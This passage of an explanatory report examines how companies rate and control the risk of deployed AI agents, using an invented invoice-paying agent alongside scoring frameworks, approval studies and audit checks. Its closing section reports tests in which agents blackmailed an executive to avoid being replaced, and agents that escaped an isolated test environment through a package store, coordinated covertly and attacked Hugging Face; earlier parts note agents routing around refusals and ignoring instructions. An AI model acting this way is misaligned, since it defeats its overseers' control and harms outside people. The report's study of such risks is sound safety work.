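| Access to external systems | Both | Reads outsiders' emails and connects to a bank |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows matching rules but uses judgement on mismatches |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Few steps, with some analysis |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | A vendor may change the model |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Low until the company adds a second agent |

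Using an outside provider raises the likelihood rating because the deployer can see and control less of the agent. Access to sensitive data is a bigger risk if the agent can keep the data between sessions. Reversibility depends partly on what happens as a result of an action. For example, staff can delete an order from their own system in a minute, but the company may still owe the supplier.

IMDA gives no scores, weights or boundaries between tiers, so two assessors could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether the agent is medium or high risk. The table is more useful for checking that they haven't forgotten anything than for assigning a tier. It can also give them a reason not to use an agent, since IMDA notes that software with fixed rules suits some tasks better.

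One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn such factors into tiers. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, it scored each type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier, where the agent works without an engineer, though a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent finds the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

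Dayos assigns a tier to each task rather than to the whole agent. For the invoice agent, ledger entries would belong in the lowest tier, but a $250 payment is harder to place. The damage from a mistake is small but may be permanent, and reviewing every invoice would take 100 hours a month. A manager could treat those 100 hours as a reason to let the agent pay by itself, or as a reason not to let it pay at all. A limit on the total is probably enough for small payments. If payments are large enough to hurt the company and nobody has time to check them, it would be safer not to use the agent.

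The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's examples, gives each agent one of five levels of agency, based on its permissions, human oversight and access to data. Agents at low levels get a quick review, those at middle levels go through an impact assessment, and those at the highest levels need a review by the company's system architects and sometimes testing. This is practical for a company with 75,000 employees and many agents. But the level combines autonomy and privilege into one number, so whoever chooses the controls still needs the two separate ratings.

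### Risk matrices and their critics

After choosing one word for likelihood and another for impact, a company usually combines them with a risk matrix, a grid that gives a rating for each pair. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that these grids can put risks in the wrong order.

Suppose the company uses a simple grid to compare three of its other agents. It calls a loss likely if it has more than a 50% chance of happening in a month, and severe if it exceeds $5,000. A loss that is both gets a high rating, a loss that is only one of these gets medium, and a loss that is neither gets low.

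| Risk | Chance in a month | Loss | Rating | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent orders goods nobody needs | 40% | $4,000 | Low | $1,600 |
| Travel agent books a hotel room twice | 70% | $500 | Medium | $350 |
| Customer service agent leaks a price list | 2% | $20,000 | Medium | $400 |

The company would deal with the purchasing agent last, although its expected loss is at least four times that of either of the other agents. The company would have had a better chance of starting with the right agent if it had picked one at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for risks like these, where more likely losses tend to be smaller.

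That pattern is common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) points out that risk management makes serious harms rarer. The invented company did this by sending every invoice above $5,000 to a person.

Cox also found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. One reason is that very different risks can get the same rating. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of a paper on the oil industry by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, gives the example of a top category for all losses above $20 million. A company using it would treat a loss of just over $20 million the same as one of $50 billion.

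Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also showed that small changes to the categories can change the order of the risks. If the company called any loss above $3,000 severe, the purchasing agent would move from low to medium, even though the agent hadn't changed. No scientific method exists for choosing these boundaries, so many people use the ones in their company's manual.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on real data by using a matrix to rate 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, with Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still ranked the infections correctly. They found the kind of error Cox predicted only after adding invented cases that fitted the trend in the data. They did confirm that very different risks can get the same rating, because the largest risk in the low category was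 1,000 times the smallest. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them. The test was fairly gentle, since none of the 12 infections fell in the high categories.

Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends logarithmic scales, in which each category covers amounts a fixed multiple of those in the one before, such as $100 to $1,000 and then $1,000 to $10,000. This separates small risks from very large ones, but many people find logarithmic scales hard to read. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, cite a survey of ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic ones.

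Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. A matrix didn't always help people understand risks better than a short paragraph of text. It worked better when the labels showed how quickly the categories grew, for example 1, 5 and 25 instead of 1, 2 and 3. According to *The Risk Matrix*, the Winton Centre's leaflet about the research, people got 7 of 18 comparisons right with a common type of matrix and 11 with a better one. The participants were members of the public, so professional risk managers might do better.

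The risk management practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices because they prompt discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also objects that critics study poorly defined matrices separately from the information people put into them. A matrix may well improve a meeting, but if the rating then determines which controls an agent gets, its errors still matter.

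### Twelve scores in ARC

In the ARC framework from Liu and colleagues, an assessor scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions instead of placing it on a grid. Five describe the agent's power: its autonomy, the scope of its decisions, the actions it can take, the systems it can reach, and its control over other agents. Three describe how a mistake could spread, whether staff could reverse it, and whether one action sets off others. The last four concern data: how sensitive it is, how long the agent remembers it, whether harmless pieces could become harmful when combined, and how it could leave the company.

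The invoice agent scores 3 on action authority because it can execute payments, and 3 on system reach because it connects to an outside bank. It scores 1 on control authority because it doesn't direct other agents. Suppose it scores 2 on each of the other nine dimensions:

total = 3 + 3 + 1 + (9 × 2) = 25

mean = 25 ÷ 12 ≈ 2.08

Without the payment tool, action authority and system reach would each fall to 2, because the agent could still write to the ledger and use several internal systems. The total would be 23 and the mean 1.92.

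The highest score determines the tier. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or works at L5. Otherwise it is medium-risk if its highest score is 2, and low-risk if every score is 1, although an autonomy level of L3 or L4 can move a borderline agent up to medium. The table compares the invoice agent with an agent that has a single high score, and with a typical agent that answers questions from company documents, as Liu and colleagues score it:

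| Agent | Scores | Total | Mean | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Two 3s, nine 2s, one 1 | 25 | 2.08 | High |
| Invoice agent without the payment tool | Eleven 2s, one 1 | 23 | 1.92 | Medium |
| Agent with a single high score | One 3, eleven 1s | 14 | 1.17 | High |
| Question-answering agent | Two 2s, ten 1s | 14 | 1.17 | Medium |

The last two agents have the same mean but belong in different tiers. Liu and colleagues intend this result, because they believe that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. They also use the mean, which they say helps to separate low risk from medium. An agent with a mean of 1.5 or more is at least medium-risk.

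The mean never changes the tier. It can reach 1.5 only if at least one score is 2 or 3, and any such score already makes the agent medium- or high-risk. The company could therefore skip the calculation and just look for the highest score.

Looking for the highest of twelve scores puts a lot of agents in the top tier. Suppose one agent in ten scores 3 on any given dimension, and the scores are independent of one another. The share of agents with at least one 3 is then

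1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

Real scores tend to rise together, which would lower this share, but Liu and colleagues' examples show the same pattern. Of their seven types of agent, four are high-risk, three are medium-risk and none is low-risk. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code is medium-risk, because it keeps information from earlier in the session and may process confidential code.

High-risk agents can need outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and sometimes board approval. If 36 of a company's 50 agents needed board approval, the directors would have little time for each. Liu and colleagues accept that the rule may seem too restrictive. They mention the note-taking software that Britain's National Health Service uses during appointments, which has high-risk features but saves doctors a lot of time. But they argue that strict rules will lead to better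 products in the long run, because developers who find a high-risk property early can build protection around it.

They are right to reject averaging, since the agent in the third row might have full authority to make payments. But a tier that contains most useful agents does little to distinguish between them, so the company also needs to record which dimensions scored 3. An agent that gives advice based on patients' records and an agent that pays suppliers may both be high-risk, but the first needs better protection for its data and the second needs a spending cap.

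Small disagreements over scores can also change the tier. The invoice agent remembers in June that a supplier changed its bank account in March. An assessor could call this long-term memory, which scores 3 and would keep the agent in the high tier even without the payment tool. As long as the agent logs in to the mailbox as a clerk, it can also email data to anyone, which arguably scores 3 for data egress. To claim the medium tier, the company has to remove the payment tool, fix the mailbox login and limit the memory.

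Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are subjective, and in one of their examples, changing a single score changes the tier. They describe a typical transaction agent as able to carry out purchases and payments, but give it 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. Its total is 15, which puts it in the medium tier. In their scoring table, an agent with full authority to execute transactions scores 3, which would raise the total to 17 and put the agent in the high tier.

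The $25,000 daily cap doesn't change the invoice agent's tier, because the agent can still execute payments. If the cap moved the agent to the medium tier, and medium-risk agents didn't need a cap, the company could remove the cap that had justified the lower tier. The company should therefore choose the tier from the inherent risk, and use the residual risk to decide whether to run the agent.

### Multiplying and averaging

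The Cloud Security Alliance multiplies its scores. Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) uses four factors and links the result to the alliance's own catalogue of controls. In an article introducing the method, the Cloud Security Alliance gives the formula:

system risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

The assessment starts by asking for the worst that could happen if the system made a mistake or somebody misused it. This is a good way to start, but multiplication can hide the answer. Suppose the company scores each factor from 1 to 3 and gives both the rent agent and the agent that looks for overcharging 2 for criticality and 2 for impact. The rent agent has low autonomy and high privilege, and the other agent has the reverse:

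rent agent = 2 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 12

overcharging agent = 2 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 12

The scores are equal even though the rent agent can empty an account and the overcharging agent can only read contracts. The invoice agent, with 2 for autonomy and 3 for permission, would score 24. That doesn't make it twice as dangerous as the rent agent, because a 2 for autonomy means only that an agent has more autonomy than one rated 1, not that it has twice as much.

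Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, use a weighted average. They assess each action separately. A language model scores the action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions of risk, and a person can review the scores. The result is a number from 0 to 100:

AURA score = 100 × (sum of each weight × its risk score) ÷ (sum of the weights)

Under their sample thresholds, the system automatically approves an action that scores below 30, adds protection between 30 and 60, and sends anything higher to a person. Scoring each action separately helps with the invoice agent, because a $40 payment to a regular supplier and a $4,900 payment to a new one could get different scores.

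The weights can cause trouble, however. As an example, Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest giving 50% of the weight to general dimensions such as accountability and fairness, 40% to those of the particular industry, and 10% to the risks of the specific action. Suppose the invoice agent wants to pay an unknown account. The risks of that action get the worst possible score of 1, while everything else looks normal and scores 0.1:

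AURA score = 100 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 19

The system would approve the payment automatically. To catch such cases, Satta Chiris and Mishra provide a separate measure of how unevenly the risk is spread, which also runs from 0 to 100 and would be 54 here. They recommend a targeted review when the average is low but the risk is concentrated. Their sample thresholds use only the average, so the company has to add this second measure to its approval rule.

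Satta Chiris and Mishra also accept that language models can't reliably assess risk by themselves, partly because they may give different answers to questions that mean the same thing. A scoring system that used the same language model as the invoice agent could make the same mistakes.

### Expected loss and the worst day

The company can avoid many of these problems by estimating losses in dollars. The best-known method for this in cybersecurity is FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk. Like the exposure formula, it multiplies how often losses occur (loss event frequency) by how large they are (loss magnitude). Analysts usually enter ranges for both and simulate the results, but single figures are enough to illustrate the method.

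Suppose 0.2% of the payments the agent makes without approval go wrong, and the company recovers none of the money. The average payment is $250:

expected loss = 0.2% × 1,840 × $250 = $920 a month

Half of this comes from the duplicate payments that get past the software check. The total is just within the board's limit of $1,000 a month for payment errors.

Attacks need a separate estimate. If the agent obeyed 1.5% of 40 malicious emails a month, as in the earlier example, and each success cost the company $5,000, the expected loss would be

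1.5% × 40 × $5,000 = $3,000 a month

The agent would make about six ordinary errors for every malicious email it obeyed, but the emails would cost more than three times as much in total. A company that measured only the error rate would miss most of the loss.

The two estimates add up to $3,920 a month. Being able to add estimates is an important advantage of using money, because tiers can't be added. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the warning in the international standard on risk assessment techniques that no particular number of low risks equals a medium one. A company with 40 medium-risk agents therefore can't tell from their tiers how much it stands to lose overall, but it can add their expected losses.

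An expected loss is least informative about the worst day. Without a daily cap, the agent could send out $490,000 in a day. If that happened once every 44 years, it would cost as much on average as all the ordinary errors:

$490,000 ÷ $920 ≈ 533 months, or 44 years

The company cannot verify that such a day is that rare, because by the 3/n rule it would need about 133 years without one to be 95% confident. Past frequency is even less reliable as a guide if the cause is misalignment.

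The cap makes the company less dependent on this guess. A $25,000 loss would have to happen about every 27 months to cost as much as the ordinary errors, and the company would notice if it did. The board should therefore limit both the average monthly loss and the most the agent can lose in a day. Setting the daily limit doesn't require estimating a probability.

Some critics of matrices would use numbers throughout. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes plans for a fully quantitative tool based on attack trees, diagrams of the ways an attacker could reach a target. A quantitative approach works well for the invoice agent, since most of its mistakes cost a known amount of money, but less well for an agent that ranks job applicants. If that agent wrongly rejects someone, the applicant bears most of the harm, and the company's expected loss may be close to zero.

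For most agents, the company can use both approaches, putting any agent with a serious high-risk property in the top tier, as ARC does, and then using expected and worst-day losses to decide which of those agents need attention first. When the main harm isn't financial, the company has to describe the harm in words and let the people responsible for it set the priority.

### Evidence from real losses

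No published research appears to show that agents in a high tier cause greater losses than agents in a medium tier. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as illustrative and based on typical deployments, not specific systems. Satta Chiris and Mishra write that the field lacks a unified, empirically validated framework for assessing agents, and offer AURA to help fill that gap. IMDA reports that Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no error rates for the three tiers.

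The evidence for older methods isn't much better. Cox found little research on whether matrices improve decisions, and JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that they do. Expected losses are easier to test because a company can compare them with its ledger. If the invented company predicts $920 a month and loses $3,000 to ordinary errors, it knows the estimate was wrong. This comparison only works for losses that happen often.

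Testing the tiers would take far more data than one company has. Suppose high-risk agents cause four serious incidents per 100 agents each year, and medium-risk agents cause two. A company with 25 agents in each tier would expect one incident a year in the high tier and one every two years in the medium tier, which is too few to tell the tiers apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow more than 1,100 agents in each tier for a year. Companies would have to score their agents the same way and then pool their records.

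The comparison could still mislead, because high-risk agents get stricter controls. If the controls worked well, those agents might cause no more losses than medium-risk agents, and the tiers would look useless. Researchers could avoid this problem by also counting the harmful actions that controls stopped. For the invoice agent, they would count every improper payment that the payment service refused, as well as those that went through.

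## Setting controls for each tier and keeping the rating current

A risk tier has no effect until a company attaches controls to it. Dayos, the automation company that sorted its IT requests into three tiers, had its agent work differently in each. The account IMDA published is Dayos's own, and Dayos sells the platform the agent runs on.

### The Dayos tiers in practice

The lowest tier, with 60% of tickets, includes password resets, status questions and access requests. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts until the ticket closes. The agent records how it classified each ticket and how confident it was, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of these records every two weeks.

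The middle tier, the 30% of tickets that need an engineer's approval, includes failed connections between systems and changes to the chart of accounts. The agent is barred from another 10%, which covers production deployments, security changes and changes to permissions. Dayos may reconsider some of these exclusions once safeguards such as live anomaly detection have proved effective.

The middle tier looks sound, but the lowest has two weaknesses. First, the employee who asks for the agent's work also confirms it. An employee can tell whether a new password works, but is a poor judge of whether they should have access to the payroll folder. Second, Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw the access after an audit, but can't take back what the employee copied in the meantime.

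How much the audit finds depends on the size of the sample, which Dayos doesn't give. Suppose the agent handles 1% of tickets wrongly and the reviewer reads 50 of them. The chance of seeing no mistakes at all is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

The reviewer would need to read about 300 tickets to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

### Limits in software and limits in prompts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports that an open-source agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's real inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting", and that it didn't stop when she told it to. No software enforced her instruction, just as none enforces a payment limit written only in the invoice agent's prompt.

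IMDA recommends software limits wherever possible, especially for higher-risk actions. One of its examples is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that limits which employee records the agent may use and how much it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that exceed those limits. The hardware also holds the salaries and account numbers, so the agent never sees them and can't leak them.

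Some rules can't become software limits. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a test for identifying those that can. A rule suits enforcement at the moment of action if software can observe the relevant facts beforehand, the rule leaves little to judgement, and correcting a violation afterwards would be too late. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, "Purchases above €5,000 require human approval" passes easily, but "Supplier ranking should remain fair" fails, so it needs careful design, periodic audits and people to handle exceptions. Koch hasn't tested the method on real deployments.

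A rule can pass Koch's test and still be incomplete. Koch warns that an agent's steps can each look harmless but add up to something unacceptable, as the two halves of the split invoice did.

Controls don't change the invoice agent's tier, but they do affect how much autonomy the company can justify. It should give each control only as much credit as the evidence supports:

| Control on the invoice agent | Where it operates | What can defeat it | Credit |
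|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask before paying more than $5,000" | Prompt | The model ignores or misreads it | None until tested |
| $5,000 limit per purchase order | Payment service | The agent matches a payment to the wrong order | Blocks larger unapproved totals on one order |
| $25,000 daily cap | Payment service | Small losses over many days | Limits the worst day |
| Duplicate check | Separate software | A changed invoice number | Stops four duplicates in five |
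| Review of large invoices | A person | Inattention | Catches 17 of 20 faulty test invoices |

A company can count a prompt as a control if testing shows that it works, but the result holds only for the model and wording tested. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards can work best for risks that are hard to define in fixed rules, such as harmful content. MSD, the pharmaceutical company that sorts agents into five levels of agency, is building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels until that software is in place.

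### What human approval catches

A reviewer is most useful when they know something the software doesn't, for instance that the goods on an invoice never arrived. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice the median length. A yes or no is enough for a simple request, but IMDA suggests letting reviewers edit a complicated plan and asking for written reasons before they decide on a high-risk action.

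Automation bias and approval fatigue both weaken human approval as a control. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much, especially one that has been right many times before. It can affect a reviewer from the first invoice of the morning. Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them, and it gets worse as the day goes on.

Most of the available figures come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of its permission requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so neither rate proves that people were careless.

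Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also showed the same commands to a classifier, a model that reviews each action automatically, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

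These results weaken the case for relying on routine approvals, but Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose if it broke. A clerk who will have to explain a missing $9,000 may check more carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The study that opens with the deleted emails is closer to office work. Its participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The published figures imply that people who approved each action separately let through about 40% of those seven. Automated review let through about 46%. The classifier's large advantage in Anthropic's test may therefore not carry over to other tools and tasks.

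Approval requests often don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should show whether people could recover from the action.

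A good approval request from the invoice agent would show the supplier, the amount, the order, whether the goods had arrived and whether the bank account had changed since the last payment. "Approve payment 48213?" would be a poor request because it leaves out these details.

People also seem to examine a whole plan more closely than a single step. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users can reject a plan over style, so the difference doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one. But it supports the designs in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that replace many small approvals with one decision about a plan. The company could give its reviewer a daily payment list grouped by purchase order, so that two $4,500 payments for the same order appear together.

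Controls also need to stop an agent from working around a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents, by design, look for another path after someone denies a request. So if the reviewer rejects a $9,000 invoice, the payment service should block the whole purchase order until a person releases it.

### How often people switch approval off

Many users avoid approval fatigue by turning off the approvals. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let any command through.

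More experienced users are more likely to let agents act without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of them, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

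That method suits programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of their code. It also suits the invoice agent's ledger entries, which can usually be restored too. It is less suitable for bank transfers, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts the agent.

The same research covered nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering. About 73% of all the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, though this share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, often without seeing the rest of the customer's system.

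### What a lower limit would cost

The invoice agent's reviewer spends 8 hours a month reviewing 160 invoices at three minutes each. If lowering the approval limit from $5,000 to $1,000 raised that number to 300, the reviews would take 15 hours a month.

If the 140 extra invoices average $1,500, the amount the agent pays without review falls from $460,000 to $250,000 a month. The saving on duplicates is much smaller. One invoice in 200 arrives twice, and the software check already stops four duplicates out of five:

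140 ÷ 200 × $1,500 × 0.2 = $210 a month

Seven hours of work would therefore save at most $30 an hour, and the extra work could increase losses. Duplicates among the largest invoices are worth more than $4,000 a month, and only the reviewer checks for them. If a longer queue made the reviewer miss another 10% of them, the company would lose more than $400, about twice what it had saved. Extending the duplicate check to the large invoices would cost almost nothing and should come first.

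The lower limit makes more sense as protection against fraud. In the earlier estimate, malicious emails cost the company $3,000 a month, at $5,000 per success. If each success led to only one payment of at most $1,000, and the reviewer refused anything larger, the monthly loss would fall to at most $600. An attacker who could trigger several payments would reduce that benefit, so the company would still need the daily cap.

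### Checking the reviewers

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without reading it, but it can also mean that there is little to reject. If duplicates are the only problem among the 160 large invoices, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them and reject fewer than one a month.

Response times are easier to interpret. If a typical approval in the logs takes 20 seconds instead of three minutes, the reviewer is spending less than an hour a month on a job that should take eight. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

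The most direct check is the company's test with faulty invoices. The result of 17 out of 20 is encouraging, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. Adding 20 more each quarter would narrow the range and show whether the reviewer's attention is slipping. Someone has to remove the test invoices before the payment run.

### Raising autonomy in stages

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, describe three patterns that form a path to more autonomy. A read-first agent can search and compare but can't change records. A prepare-and-approve agent drafts each action for a person to confirm. A standard-case agent completes narrowly defined cases alone and hands off everything else. They consider the last pattern suitable only after performance is stable and governance is in place, and they advise small and medium-sized companies not to start with autonomous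 high-value payments.

They don't specify what "stable" means in numbers, so the invented company has to decide for itself. Its plan might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | What reverses the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read first | Match invoices while clerks pay them | The security team confirms that its access is read-only | It opens records unrelated to invoices |
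| 2. Prepare and approve | Draft every payment for a person to approve | Its matches agree with the clerks' on 2,000 invoices, apart from an agreed number of errors | Errors exceed that number |
| 3. Standard cases | Pay exact matches of up to $1,000 | 3,000 checked drafts with none outside its authority, and the payment service refuses test payments above the limit | Any unauthorised payment |
| 4. Wider limit | Pay invoices of up to $5,000 | Another 3,000 clean payments, including two month-ends | Any unauthorised payment, or eight ordinary errors in a month |

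If none of 3,000 payments is unauthorised, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate of unauthorised payments is below 0.1%. Reaching 3,000 payments takes about six weeks in stage 2 and somewhat longer in stage 3, when the agent pays fewer invoices alone.

Before an agent leaves stage 2, someone other than the regular reviewer has to check its work. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. A company that treats a near-perfect approval rate as proof that the agent is trustworthy could give more autonomy to an agent whose drafts the reviewer has stopped reading.

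The threshold of eight ordinary errors allows for chance. At the earlier error rate of 0.2%, the agent makes about 3.7 errors in 1,840 payments. If that rate held, eight or more errors would still occur in about one month out of 29, so eight is a good reason to investigate and step back in the meantime. One unauthorised payment is enough reason to do the same, because the company expects none.

Moving the agent back to an earlier stage has to be possible in practice. The payment service should be able to cut the agent's limit to zero at once, without waiting for a committee. IMDA says a system should deny actions by default when the human approver can't be reached. It also warns that staff can lose basic skills once an agent has taken over their work. If the clerks have forgotten how to match invoices, the company couldn't pay its suppliers after returning to stage 1.

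Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, expanded its use of coding agents in a similar way. From October 2025 it gave them only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without MCP connections to outside tools. During this phase it built central logging and had testers attack its safeguards. It then began extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow. The published account describes lessons from the first phase but not which results would have led GovTech to reverse the expansion.

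### When to rate an agent again

A review once a year is too slow for a system that can change in an afternoon. IMDA recommends defining in advance which events start a review. For the invoice agent, the list should include at least these:

- **A new model version.** The company repeats its tests and restarts its counts of clean payments.
- **A new tool or permission.** It works out the agent's effective privilege again.
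- **New data.** If the agent starts reading suppliers' websites, more outsiders can influence it.
- **An incident or near miss.** A payment that the service refused counts, even though no money left the account.
- **A change in oversight.** A new reviewer, a longer queue or a different approval setting can alter the agent's real autonomy.
- **A change in the business or the law.** Buying a competitor could double the number of invoices.

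IMDA would match the depth of review to the change, with a light check for small prompt edits and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. This works if the important limits are enforced in software. If the $5,000 limit exists only in the prompt, deleting one sentence removes the control, and a reviewer might well classify that deletion as a small edit.

Vendors can also change an agent's autonomy without touching the model. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans with the classifier reviewing actions in place of the user. Suppose a company on the Team plan had rated the agent on the assumption that a programmer approved each command. Unless the company or its programmers had already fixed the setting, the rating was out of date that day. (Anthropic left the change optional for Enterprise customers at first, to give administrators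 time to review it.)

Some changes aren't announced, so the company should also look for signs that a rating is out of date. The logs may show a model version or tool that isn't in the agent's record. The named owner may have left the company. Approval times may have fallen, or users may have added standing permissions. For the invoice agent, an unusual number of payments just under $5,000 would be a warning that someone, or the agent, is working around the limit.

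### What an auditor should ask to see

An internal auditor needs a document stating that each control exists and evidence that it worked. Koch suggests that the company specify the evidence and the person responsible when it designs the control. For an approval limit, the evidence would be a log that nobody can alter, showing who requested the payment, who approved it and when. For access limits, it would include the permissions the company issued and a log of the actions the system refused.

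The auditor of the invoice agent could ask for:

- the current rating, the reasons for it, and every change to the model, prompt, tools and permissions since;
- the approval records for 25 large payments from the bank statement, because a list produced by the agent might leave some out;
- a live test in which a copy of the agent requests $5,001 and the payment service refuses;
- the results of the faulty-invoice tests, along with approval times for each reviewer;
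- the evidence for the last increase in autonomy, and the name of the person who accepted the risk;
- a demonstration that staff can switch the agent off and pay suppliers without it.

An empty log of refused actions is worth investigating, because it may mean either that the agent never tried anything forbidden or that the check is not running. The live test would help to tell which.

Evidence from vendors may be harder to get. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found that most developers share little information about safety and evaluations. An auditor may therefore have to rely on the company's own tests, or ask the company to include a right to see the vendor's test results in its next contract.

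The best available figure on how ready companies are for such an audit is from a Cloud Security Alliance survey, cited by Koch and Wellbrock. It reports that 68% of the organisations surveyed can't clearly distinguish what their agents do from what people do. An auditor at one of these organisations could find a clerk's name on all 25 approvals and still not know whether the clerk had approved any of them. The survey figure doesn't measure how many companies audit their agents or update the ratings.

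## Tests and incidents in which agents exceeded their limits

The invoice agent that splits a bill to avoid waiting for approval is a made-up example, but developers and a government institute have published detailed accounts of real agents that exceeded their authority. Most of these accounts come from tests, where investigators can read an agent's written reasoning as well as its action log. Software enforced some of the limits that the agents crossed, while others were stated only in a prompt or not stated at all.

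### Simulated company agents

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers as agents in simulated companies. In its best-known scenario, an agent could read a company's email and send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the agent and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

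No software stopped the agents from sending the threat. When the researchers added an instruction not to use personal information as leverage, blackmail became less common but didn't stop. It nearly disappeared when they removed both the plan to replace the agent and any conflict between the agent's goal and the company's.

The scenario was artificial in that it left the agent few ways to protect its goal other than blackmail, and the same small set of emails revealed both the affair and the plan to replace the agent. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. It has since reported that its newer models no longer resort to blackmail in this test, but the test is famous, and a model could learn to pass it without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere. The percentages show that the models of 2025 could resort to blackmail under pressure, but they give little idea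 of how often an agent with a real mailbox would do so.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems to decide which safeguards they need. In July 2026 it ran a test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had its own computer with ordinary programming tools and had to break into a target program through one specified flaw. The agents worked without human approval, many for days. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity to measure the models' full ability.

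The agents' privilege looked narrow because they had no direct internet access and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they could install software packages from an internal store, which fetched the packages from outside.

That store gave the agents far more effective privilege than OpenAI intended. On 8 July, agents discovered that others could see what they wrote there, and they started using it as a message board. Some also found a previously unknown flaw in the store's software and used it to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents used the board over the next few days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

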